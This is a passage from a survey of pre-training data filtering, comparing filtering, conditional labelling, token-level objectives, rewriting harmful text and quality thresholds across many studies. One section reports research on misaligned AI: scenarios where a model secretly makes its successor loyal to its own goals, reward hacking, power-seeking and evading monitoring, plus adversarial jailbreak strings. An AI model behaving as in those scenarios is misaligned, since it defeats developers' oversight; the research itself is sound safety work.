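Filtering out toxicity lowered the score by 1.1 points, and filtering out personal information lowered it by 0.7. The same network without pre-training scored 53.4, so the toxicity-filtered model kept about 94% of the gain from pre-training. Nearly half of its loss came from one task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, where the ordinary model's score varied by almost three points between repetitions. Only the fine-tuning was repeated, so the error bars don't include random variation between pre-training runs.

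Filtering reduced performance more on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. Conditional training did slightly better than ordinary training on this test.

In the Python experiments, filtering was the only one of the five methods that matched ordinary training on HumanEval's pass@100 score, the share of programming problems for which at least one of 100 attempts passes automatic tests. Conditional training did no better than the weighting methods. Yet filtering had the largest divergence from Codex, probably because Codex often writes untidy code and a model that avoids such code differs more from it.

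None of the methods made the output collapse into repetition. Conditional training, and to some extent filtering, narrowed the range of words across samples. The other three methods kept that range, but their output was slightly more repetitive within a sample.

### Feedback throughout or only at the end

Korbak and colleagues also asked whether developers could train normally and bring in the scores later. They took the ordinary models at 50% and 90% of the way through training and used the scores only for the remainder. On personal information, conditional training from the start reached a misalignment score of 0.0013. Using it for the second half gave 0.0018, and using it for the last tenth gave 0.0023. (The paper prints "3.3B tokens" for this last run, but that is the entire training budget. A tenth of it is about 330 million, the figure in the paper's captions.)

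Even a tenth is far more than developers usually use for fine-tuning; the examples that Korbak and colleagues cite range from 0.1% to 1.6%. However, they left out reinforcement learning, then the leading post-training method, because it did worse than supervised fine-tuning when they tried it. The result is therefore evidence that starting early works better than adding the same kind of supervision late, but it doesn't show that early feedback beats post-training as the large laboratories practise it. Later papers on safety labels also favour starting early, including *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) and *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026).

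### Is the trade-off inevitable?

The survey rests its "inevitable trade-off" on these experiments, but their design makes filtering's loss of capability hard to generalise.

The filtered model was trained more than once on the documents that passed the filter, while the ordinary model was trained on new ones. But the training text was only a sample of the Pile, and the researchers could have replaced the discarded documents with acceptable ones from the rest. Their experiment therefore represents a developer who has run out of text, and one with more text available might lose much less capability.

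The bias in the divergence from GPT-3 does not easily explain why filtering did worse than conditional training. Korbak and colleagues put the "good" mark in front of GPT-3's samples when they measured the conditionally trained model, so that model was also penalised for avoiding what GPT-3 writes. Two plausible causes of the difference are repeated training on the retained text and the content of the discarded text. A limit of one name per 3,500 characters would exclude almost all news reports and biographies, which is far more than protecting private people requires.

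The gain in alignment is also uncertain, because the classifier used to select the training text also scored the output. If Detoxify misses veiled insults, a model can keep producing them and still get an excellent score. This affects all five methods, so it matters less for ranking them than for judging how much alignment improved in exchange for the lost capability.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compares common web filters with the unfiltered pool and finds pre-training "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality text. The balance between deleting text and keeping it may therefore be different in a larger model.

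### Larger models and replaced text

In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at NVIDIA (2023) tested filtering where the developer has spare text to replace what is removed. They trained models of 357 million, 1.3 billion and 8.3 billion parameters. They divided the corpus into passages of 2,000 tokens and scored each with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. Their filter removed the 4.14% of passages that scored 0.5 or more and replaced them with non-toxic passages. In their version of conditional training, they kept every passage but started most of the toxic and most of the clearly non-toxic ones with a plain English label such as "This is a non-toxic post."

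When the removed text was replaced, filtering had almost no effect on capability. The filtered models of the two smaller sizes did slightly better than ordinary ones on five language benchmarks, and the largest did 0.1% worse. The filtered models were also better at detecting offensive text. But filtering reduced toxicity much less than labelling did. The researchers measured how often at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt was toxic. Averaged over the two smaller sizes, filtering reduced this rate by 17% and labelling by 61%. For the largest model, the reductions were 20% and 70%.

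They also trained one pair of 357-million-parameter models to imitate the older practice of deleting whole documents without replacing anything. Deleting 2.5% of the documents reduced accuracy on the language benchmarks by 1% and the ability to detect offensive text by 8%. This is some evidence that replacement protects capability. However, the two filters also differed in whether they scored passages or whole documents, and a single pair of runs could differ by a percentage point by chance.

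Labelling achieved most of its reduction in toxicity only when the researchers put the non-toxic label in front of the prompt. Without the label, the reduction was roughly 7%, less than filtering achieved. The researchers ran the language benchmarks without labels, so they measured the low toxicity with the label and the undamaged accuracy without it. On the one task they tested both with and without the label, writing short descriptions from structured data, the label did no harm.

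Developers have since used labels in much larger models. Korbak and colleagues mention that Google labelled a fraction of PaLM 2's pre-training text with control tokens and obtained good results on toxicity.

### When the best text runs out

The same comparison is possible with quality scores. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate documents from one to five for writing, expertise, educational value, accuracy and efficiency. They put the overall rating, in words from "low" to "high", at the start of each document. In one experiment, they trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch and labelled only part of the mathematics and code, which made up about 22% of the training tokens. It averaged 48.7 on eight benchmarks, against 43.1 for an ordinary model trained on the same mixture.

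One experiment compared labelling with filtering by further training a 7.5-billion-parameter model, which had already processed 95 billion tokens, on a mathematics corpus. One version saw only the top tier of documents, another the top two tiers and a third the top three, each for up to eight passes. Adding lower tiers helped at every level of computing power tested, and the advantage grew as training went on. The top-tier version started getting worse after about 10²¹ arithmetic operations, probably because it was memorising a small set of documents.

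This supports the view that repetition causes much of the capability lost through filtering. But it isn't quite a test of filtering against labelling, because the filtered documents had labels too. The comparison shows that a model benefits from training on both good and mediocre text when labels distinguish them, but not whether the mediocre text would also help a model trained without labels.

Labelling can run into the same shortage. When Cui and colleagues trained on code, only about 3.5% of the documents belonged to the top tier. The finished model scored 36.0% on HumanEval when asked for "high" quality and 44.8% when asked for "medium-low", compared with 35.6% for ordinary training. The researchers think the top tier contained too many formulaic examples, which the model learned to imitate. A developer who labels text can choose another label after training, whereas a filter's threshold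 is fixed before training begins. But the developer has to find the best label, which differed between benchmarks. When given no label, the mathematics model scored 35.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, below the 38.9% of ordinary training.

### Using bad text without learning to write it

Conditional training teaches a model to write unwanted text as well as wanted text. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that replacing their non-toxic label with the toxic one will produce toxic output. The risk is greatest when a developer publishes the model's parameters, because users can then add any label.

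*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise that works on individual tokens. The toxic tokens stay in the document as context for predicting later tokens, but the objective omits the terms for predicting the toxic tokens themselves. If a reply follows an insult, the model is trained to predict the reply from the insult, but not to predict the insult. A second version applies unlikelihood training to the most toxic tokens.

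They tested both on OLMo 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, by mixing toxic Reddit discussions into the last four billion tokens of its training. The Reddit text made up about 5% of those tokens. For comparison, one model saw only the non-toxic sentences of these discussions, as it would after filtering, and another was trained on all the sentences in the ordinary way. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activations to measure how well it could separate toxic comments from harmless ones.

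The model that had seen only the non-toxic sentences was no better at this than the original OLMo. Both new methods beat the model trained on everything, while producing much less toxic text. The version that ignores toxic tokens had no visible drawback. Unlikelihood training made the model worse at predicting harmless Reddit text, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 17.91, against 17.19 for the model trained only on the non-toxic sentences. This is consistent with the concern that penalising every token in a toxic sentence also penalises ordinary words. On OLMo's usual training text, all the methods performed alike. Since OLMo had learned nearly everything else before the experiment began, the results don't show what these methods would do over an entire pre-training run.

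Another weakness of labels is that the surrounding text can override them. In Korbak and colleagues' adversarial tests, an abusive prompt could still make a model produce abuse when it had been asked for good text. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends conditional training from two marks to 844 features of the text and feeds them to the model through a separate channel that the prompt cannot alter. The resulting three-billion-parameter model resisted adversarial prompts better than ordinary models steered by instructions or by changes to their internal activations. With so many features, a developer also doesn't have to decide before training which few properties will matter.

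A developer who filters out dangerous knowledge may not want the model to understand the removed text at all. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with a method related to unlikelihood training. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the most medical 20% of tokens from an educational web corpus. At regular intervals during pre-training, they also adjusted the model to be worse at predicting some of the removed documents.

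They then measured how much medical text an adversary would need to undo the treatment by fine-tuning. At about one billion parameters, the model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, and the model with added suppression needed 2.09 million. Suppression did somewhat more damage to biology, the nearest subject they wanted to keep, and slightly raised the prediction error on general text. Filtering alone gave a slightly lower error on general text than no filtering, even though it removed a fifth of the corpus. But the general test contained only the kinds of documents that the filter keeps, and the filtered model had seen more of those because it was trained for just as long as the unfiltered one.

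## Experiments on removing toxic text and text about misaligned AI

A model trained on text without insults should be less likely to insult people. It may also be worse at detecting insults, which matters if its developer wants it to moderate comments or decline abusive requests. Early filtering experiments measured only the toxicity of the output.

Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) used a language model as a filter in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 366 gigabytes of web text and wrote "trigger phrases" expressing racist, jingoistic or hateful views. They then used the model to calculate how probable each phrase was as a continuation of each document's opening. If a white supremacist slogan would be a natural next sentence on a page, the page probably expresses similar views. They removed documents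 containing words on a blocklist, and then any document that made one of the phrases too probable, which left about 96% of the text.

Eleven of the researchers' colleagues labelled a sample by hand and judged 9.4% of the documents marked for removal to be harmful, compared with 0.7% of the others. The method was therefore far better than chance at finding harmful documents, but nearly nine in ten of the marked documents were acceptable, including some that explained or opposed racism.

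Ngo and colleagues then trained models with 355 million parameters on different versions of the corpus. The model trained on the fully filtered text produced less toxic output than the models trained on unfiltered text or on text filtered with the blocklist alone. The unfiltered model predicted ordinary text best. The fully filtered model did better than the blocklist model, even though its training text had gone through both filters.

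They suggested that the loss arose partly because the tests contain hateful text, which a filtered model predicts badly, but their follow-up with smaller models counts against this. The blocklist lowered accuracy on LAMBADA, the last-word test, from 49.0% to 46.2%, and raised perplexity on a news benchmark by 10%. When they removed the test examples that contained blocklisted words, both gaps barely changed.

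### Less toxic output, weaker recognition

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023; final version 2024), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues measured how well models recognise toxic text as well as how much they generate. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the age, sources and filtering of the training text. For the toxicity filter, they used Perspective API to score documents from 0 to 1 and discarded those above a threshold, testing five thresholds in all.

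They measured toxic output by giving the models prompts designed to provoke it. They measured how well each model recognised toxic text by fine-tuning it on labelled examples of hateful or offensive text and testing it on new ones. They also fine-tuned the models to answer questions and tested them on 27 datasets. The table gives the results for C4 as changes from the model trained on the full dataset.

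| Documents removed | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognition of toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Toxicity below 0.06 | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

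Filtering at a threshold of 0.5 reduces toxic output by 35% and lowers performance at recognising toxic text and at answering questions by about 2% each. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 nearly triples the loss in recognition. Almost all of this extra loss comes from DynaHate, a collection of hateful and harmless texts that people wrote to fool classifiers. On the two other collections, accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. It seems that a model trained on little abusive text can still learn to spot obvious abuse from labelled examples, but misses more of the disguised abuse.

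The last row shows the reverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents. It gave the best recognition on every dataset and the most toxic output.

Each row represents a single model, so the small differences are uncertain. The paper gives two sets of scores for the unfiltered C4 model, which differ by 1.9 percentage points on one recognition test. But recognition fell with every step to a stricter threshold on both C4 and the Pile, which is unlikely to be chance.

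Longpre and colleagues did not replace the text they removed, and they acknowledge that this may explain the weaker question answering. Their experiments with a quality filter suggest that the content of the removed text also matters. They used the classifier from Google's PaLM model, which favours text resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Removing the 27% of C4 that scored worst improved question answering by 1.2%, whereas removing 24% with the toxicity filter reduced it by 2.0%. Prabhumoye and colleagues did replace what they removed and found slightly better recognition after filtering, but they removed only about 4% of their passages.

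The loosest quality filter, which removed 9% of C4, gave the largest average gain in question answering, 2.5%. Academic and biomedical questions gained about 6%, while questions about books got worse at every threshold. Stricter quality filters also improved recognition of toxicity, by up to 1.8%. (One caption in the paper states the opposite, but the numbers below it show an improvement.)

All the quality filters made the output more toxic, by 7% to 11%. This may be partly because well-written text is often rude. Books had some of the highest quality scores in the Pile and the most profanity. But this can't be the full explanation, because removing the *best* documents also raised toxic output by almost 10%. The Apertus developers skipped their toxicity filter for text that an educational-quality classifier had selected. That may be safe with a classifier that looks for teaching material,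 but it would not have been safe with the PaLM classifier.

Longpre and colleagues advise developers to prioritise the model's ability to recognise toxic text during pre-training and to reduce toxic output afterwards. Meta made a similar choice that year. In *Llama 2* (2023), Touvron, Martin and colleagues explain that they did not filter the pre-training text further for toxicity. They wanted the model to be useful for tasks such as classifying hate speech, and to avoid accidentally erasing demographic groups from the data. They also expected safety training to need fewer examples as a result. They warned users not to deploy the models without substantial safety training. They estimated that only about 0.2% of the English documents were probably toxic, so the choice may have made little difference, but Meta did not publish a filtered Llama 2 for comparison.

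### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, 2025) tested whether pre-training a model on toxic text makes it easier to train the model out of writing such text later. They trained copies of OLMo 1B on about 20 billion tokens of C4 and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, with two models trained at each level.

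Their reasoning starts from the way networks store concepts. A concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in the space of a network's internal activations. A network has to represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as

E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j,

where each v is a direction of length one. The value is zero if the direction is perpendicular to all the others, and one if it coincides with another or points exactly the opposite way. Suppose toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with medical vocabulary. Moving the activations one unit away from toxicity then also moves them 0.8 units away from medical vocabulary, so the model becomes politer but worse at medicine.

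They first tested this on a tiny network with 12 features and four dimensions. The largest overlap between N directions in M dimensions is at least √((N−M)/((N−1)M)), however the network arranges them, which is 0.43 in this case. Features with few training examples were more entangled than the rest, but their entanglement fell towards the others' level of about 0.8 as the researchers added examples.

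For the OLMo models, the researchers used a less direct measure. They trained a simple classifier on each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, to separate toxic from harmless statements. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained with none. More heads also had very accurate classifiers, which matters because the steering method described below changes only the 30 heads with the most accurate ones. An accurate classifier shows that a head contains information about toxicity, but not that this information is separate from other concepts.

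As a practical test, the researchers checked whether toxicity became easier to remove. They tried steering, which pushes the activations away from the toxic direction while the model writes, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common post-training method that uses pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives average toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, and the prediction loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better. It pairs treatments that ended with a similar loss.

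| Training text and treatment | ToxiGen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, untreated | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan, untreated | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Clean, DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
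| 10% 4chan, DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model. After weak steering or DPO, it was clearly less toxic than the clean model, at almost the same loss. With heavier steering, this advantage remained on ToxiGen but disappeared on RealToxicityPrompts. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the 4chan model was only slightly less toxic than the clean one. With more than 10% 4chan text, the steered models became more toxic again.

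The researchers also attacked the models with automatically generated strings of characters meant to make a model comply with harmful requests. Under strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% of the time against the 4chan model. With 200 prompts, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

Li and colleagues overstate their work when they describe it as a definitive answer to whether developers should filter toxic text. They compared C4 with a mixture containing far more abuse than an ordinary web crawl, so they didn't test filtered web text against unfiltered web text. The 4chan models also trained on more tokens in total, because the researchers kept the amount of C4 constant. But the experiment shows that a more toxic base model can become a less toxic finished model, so a developer can't choose a filter by testing base models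 alone.

### Rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

Developers can also keep the information in harmful text and change how they present it. Maini and colleagues gave each web document a harm score from 0 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. They used a language model to rewrite documents with scores of 1 to 3 as lessons, podcasts or conversations that explain why the subject is sensitive. They turned documents with scores of 4 and 5 into dialogues in which one speaker politely refuses a harmful request, and then turned those dialogues into articles on moral education.

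One of their examples is a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about the picture, and the parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of the country's history. The opening of the conversation leaves out the place and year, and describes people hanging from trees, which are not in the original. Rewriting preserves more than deletion does, but the text the model learns from is no longer a historical source.

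To test the method, Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the text. They gave every model the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusals. After this tuning, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, so the researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics and tested them again.

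| Pre-training text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All documents, unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

Training on safe documents alone made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Maini and colleagues think it never learned to respond to unsafe text because it had never seen any. A difference of five percentage points between two models is modest evidence for that. The later improvements are larger, but they do not come only from exposure to harmful subjects, because the refusal dialogues directly teach the model to refuse.

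The lowest rate, about 8%, required a further step. The researchers inserted a warning tag at a random 5% of token positions in harmful documents. When the finished model generates text, a search procedure called SafeBeam compares several possible continuations and discards the half that the model predicts are most likely to be followed by the tag. When the researchers introduced the tag only during instruction tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded after the mathematics training.

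### Text about misaligned AI

The web also contains a lot of writing about AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off. A language model trained on this text might behave like those systems when it is told that it is an AI assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) calls this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment.

One experiment compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, a blocklist removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the documents, and some of the remaining text was repeated to make up the difference. The training data for other models kept this discussion and included added artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face a dangerous choice and behave either well or badly. These artificial documents imitated news articles, research papers, textbooks and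 fiction.

The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The artificial documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 were based on a textbook, and the researchers kept them separate as a check. This table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The figures after post-training are for models whose instructions described them as helpful, honest and harmless.

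| Training text | Main questions, before post-training | Main questions, after | Held-out questions, before | Held-out questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 33.5 | 39.6 | 31.3 |
| AI discussion removed | 30.9 | 27.7 | 21.7 | 23.1 |
| Bad examples added | 50.8 | 20.9 | 40.1 | 14.5 |
| Good examples added | 9.2 | 9.3 | 5.9 | 7.1 |
| AI discussion removed, good examples added | 4.2 | 7.3 | 4.0 | 5.9 |

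Filtering reduced misaligned choices, but adding good examples reduced them much more. Doing both was only slightly better than adding good examples alone. Without the description of the assistant's character, doing both was slightly worse after post-training (15.6% misaligned choices against 13.2%).

The model given bad examples throughout training made more misaligned choices than the unfiltered model before post-training, but fewer afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest, as Li and colleagues do for toxicity, that early exposure makes the behaviour easier to correct. But when they added the bad examples only in the last tenth of training or later, the rate of misaligned choices after post-training was about 42%, well above the unfiltered model's. Adding good examples only in the last 1% of training produced almost the same result after post-training as adding them throughout.

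The effect of filtering is less certain than it appears from the table. Each question has two options, so a model guessing at random would choose the misaligned one half the time, and the unfiltered model's 45% is close to that. The unfiltered model also had the strongest tendency of the models compared to favour an option because of its position. The researchers presented each question with its options in both orders, which pulls the score of a model with this bias towards 50%. They also reused the unfiltered model's main training run from an earlier project. Some of the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models may come from these differences.

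The filtered model had a similar problem in the personality tests, where before post-training it chose more manipulative, narcissistic and psychopathic answers than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues think the filtered model had learned so little about how an AI system should behave that its answers became closer to random.

Guessing can't explain the large effect of good examples, but the effect may be narrow. The researchers wrote about 2,800 good documents for each of the main questions. Stories about kind and reliable AI characters worked much less well, and the researchers acknowledge that the artificial documents may have worked mainly because they resembled the test. Good examples also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model behaves badly in general after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. OLMo 2, an ordinary open model of about the same size,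 made misaligned choices on only 7.7% of the main questions after its own post-training, so a developer can get a low misalignment score on this test without adding any such documents.

Adding good examples lowered the average score on seven capability benchmarks by two to four percentage points, from 49% to between 45% and 47%. Filtering alone lowered it by one point. Some individual scores changed more. With good examples throughout training, accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 66% to 55%, where guessing would score 50%. The model that combined good examples with filtering scored 66% on PIQA but lost 11 points in mathematics. Some of this variation is probably random, because each mixture had only one training run.

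Tice and colleagues do not recommend filtering as the main approach, because finding every relevant document is hard and good examples worked better without filtering. They also argue that a model trained on filtered data has seen little about what makes an action dangerous. Many of their good documents describe an AI system that considers the harmful option and explains why it rejects it. They would still filter text that could help a model evade oversight, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor its reasoning.

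Removing discussion of AI could also cause problems that multiple-choice questions would miss. During reinforcement learning, a model may discover reward hacking, getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of completing it. A model that has never read about reward hacking lacks context for what happened and may draw a broader lesson from the reward, for example that people want it to cheat. The filtered model would also be less useful to researchers and officials who want help understanding AI risks.

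A more basic objection applies to training on good examples as well as to filtering. Power is useful for almost any goal, so a capable system with its own plans could have reason to seek power whatever text it was trained on. Changing the training text might then remove the early signs of misalignment without removing the cause. Tice and colleagues' experiments can't settle this, because their models are too weak to carry out such plans.

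### Recognising harm and declining to cause it

An effective filter leaves few documents that begin like a harmful request, so the objective hardly constrains how the model responds to such a request. The model may change the subject, or it may help, since people who ask for instructions in ordinary text often receive them. To refuse reliably, it must learn from text in which someone refuses.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* reports experiments that measure recognition and behaviour in the same models. The researchers again trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, using Maini and colleagues' rewritten documents, refusals and tags. They introduced this material at the start of pre-training, or after training the model on only safe documents for the first 20% or 60%. For comparison, they trained another model on only safe documents throughout.

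Immediately after pre-training, the model trained only on safe documents was the most likely to complete harmful requests. With ordinary sampling, the safest models were those that received the new material after 20% or 60% of training. Yet a simple classifier could separate safe from harmful text most easily using the activations of the model that received the new material from the start, especially if that material included tags. That model was the safest only with SafeBeam, which uses the model's own prediction of a tag.

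Li and colleagues' 4chan models show a similar gap between recognition and behaviour. They distinguished toxic text better than the clean models did, but also wrote more of it until the researchers intervened. Recognition reduces harm only if training or the generation method makes the model act on it.

Average capability hardly depended on when the model received the material. The model that received it from the start scored 37.2% across seven benchmarks, and the safe-only model scored 36.1%. The difference was much larger on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, at 12.7% against 6.0%. The comparison does not include a model trained on the original unfiltered text, so the rewritten documents may have added knowledge that the harmful originals would not have added.

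The case for filtering toxic text is therefore strongest for a developer who expects people to use the base model as it is, because those users will get its default behaviour. A developer who controls the post-training has more reason to keep some of that text, provided the training also includes examples of how to respond to it.

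## Experiments on quality thresholds and the amount of data left

Developers expect quality filtering to improve a model's capability, whereas with toxicity filtering they hope to keep the loss small. Longpre and colleagues found both effects in C4. Removing the worst-written quarter of the text improved question answering, while removing a similar share for toxicity reduced it. How much a quality filter helps depends on the scorer, how much text the threshold leaves, and how long the developer trains the model.

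### Gains from strict filters

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) set up a controlled comparison of filters in *DataComp-LM*. Every filter starts from the same 240-trillion-token collection of web text, or a random part of it, and every model of a given size is trained the same way. The main score averages results on 22 tasks, with 0 for random guessing and 100 for perfect answers.

One experiment with 1.4-billion-parameter models compared seven ways of selecting text from a corpus already cleaned with simple rules. Training on the cleaned corpus alone gave a score of 27.5. The best selector, a small classifier based on words and word pairs, raised the score to 30.2. Three of the seven lowered it, including one that ranked pages by how likely other pages were to link to them.

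Experiments with seven-billion-parameter models varied the classifier's examples of good text. The model scored 35.7 when these came from Wikipedia and 41.0 when they came from instruction-tuning data and popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. The threshold mattered less. Keeping the top 20% of documents gave 38.7, the top 15% gave 39.8 and the top 10% gave 41.0, but on a broader set of 53 tasks, 15% did as well as 10%.

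The finished dataset, DCLM-Baseline, has 3.8 trillion tokens, about 1.6% of the original collection. A seven-billion-parameter model trained mostly on this text answered 64% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% but used 6.6 times as much computing power in training.

In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) selected pages for educational value instead. They had a language model rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for usefulness in school teaching, and trained a smaller model to predict the ratings. Keeping pages rated 3 or higher reduced their 15-trillion-token corpus, FineWeb, to the 1.3 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. They then trained a separate model with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each corpus. Filtering raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37%, and the score on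 ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%.

According to *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes another filtered corpus, a threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion tokens, about four times as many as a threshold of 3. Penedo and colleagues chose between thresholds by training on only 28 billion tokens, about 2% of what the threshold of 3 leaves, so their test could not show how much running out of text would harm a model.

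### What a smaller pool costs

Raising the threshold improves the average document but leaves fewer documents. Suppose a developer has a pool of 1 trillion tokens and enough computing power to train on 500 billion. If the filter keeps half of the pool, the model trains on each remaining document once. If it keeps 10%, only 100 billion tokens remain and the model has to train on them five times.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured what repeated text is worth by training more than 400 models. Up to about four passes, repeated text was almost as good as new text. One model with 8.7 billion parameters saw 44 billion tokens four times, and its final loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model trained on 178 billion different tokens. After about 16 passes, further repetition added little. They summarise this in a formula for effective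 data, the amount of new text that would be equally useful:

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*)).

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. In the example, U is 100 billion and R is 4, so the five passes are equivalent to 451 billion new tokens. The table applies the formula to other thresholds and to a budget ten times as large.

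| Share of the pool kept | Passes, 500-billion budget | Effective tokens (billions) | Passes, 5-trillion budget | Effective tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 500 | 5 | 4,511 |
| 50% | 1 | 500 | 10 | 3,884 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 485 | 25 | 2,594 |
| 10% | 5 | 451 | 50 | 1,543 |
| 5% | 10 | 388 | 100 | 799 |
| 1% | 50 | 154 | 500 | 160 |

These figures account only for the quantity of text. If better text counted for more, keeping 10% would start to help at the smaller budget once an average retained token counted for 1.11 times as much as an average token from the whole pool. At the larger budget, it would have to count for 2.9 times as much. The same filter can therefore help a small training run and harm a large one. The formula also overestimates the benefit of heavy repetition. It predicts that the benefit levels off, but some of Muennighoff and colleagues' models got worse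 when trained on text repeated 44 times.

### Selecting too hard on an imperfect score

A strict threshold can do damage even when no text is repeated, because it narrows the range of text. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, used the kind of classifier that had filtered web text for the Pile. It was trained to distinguish ordinary crawled pages from pages that Reddit users had linked to. He made six training sets with increasingly strict filtering, discarding between 41% and 93% of documents. He collected more raw text for the stricter filters so that every set was 40 gigabytes, and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each.

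Average accuracy on 13 tasks rose and then fell as the filter became stricter. All the models had the same amount of text, so repetition cannot explain the fall. Gao attributes it to Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being a good guide to a goal once people select strongly for it. With a loose threshold, the classifier mostly removes junk, but with a strict one it also removes acceptable documents and keeps those that look most like its examples.

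Gao tested this by using other classifiers to estimate how much of each training set resembled books or medical abstracts. The book-like share stayed roughly constant until the filter discarded about 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. The medical share dropped with less filtering. In both cases, accuracy on related tasks fell only after somewhat more filtering. Several of the 13 tasks showed no clear trend, and the best threshold differed between tasks, so the experiment gives stronger evidence that over-filtering happens than of the threshold where it begins. GPT-3's developers had discarded about 98.7% of their crawled documents with a similar method.

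Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, explain why a strict filter need not bring the training text closer to its reference collection. An ideal classifier ranks a document by the ratio

r(x) = p_ref(x)/p_web(x),

where p_ref(x) is its probability in the reference collection and p_web(x) its probability on the web. Suppose that friendly explanations make up 10% of the reference collection and 5% of the web, while formal definitions make up 1% and 0.1%. The ratios are 2 and 10, so a strict filter keeps the definitions and discards the explanations, although explanations are ten times as common in the reference collection. A style of writing can thus score badly just because many people on the web use it.

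The experiments used models with 350 million parameters, trained on increasingly selective subsets that each had enough text to avoid repetition. For most reference collections, stricter filtering raised accuracy on the easier ARC questions. But the models' predictions of the reference collection itself improved at first, then got worse. For two of the collections, models trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted the collection worse than a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

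They also tested whether training on high-scoring text makes a model better at predicting low-scoring text, as one might expect if the score measured general quality. It did when they created "bad" documents by shuffling the words of ordinary ones, but not consistently when they used the classifier's scores. This suggests that the classifier's scores largely reflect style and subject. Selecting better encyclopedic prose therefore won't reliably benefit speakers of low-scoring dialects.

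### Thresholds for different training budgets

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* that the best threshold depends on how long the model will train. They trained CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, using a pool of 128 million image–caption pairs. A popular filter kept the best 10%. After 128 million training examples, counting repeats, the model trained on filtered data was ahead of the one trained on unfiltered data by an average of 7.5 percentage points across 18 tasks. The unfiltered-data model overtook it after about 450 million examples, when the other model had been trained on each filtered pair about 35 times.

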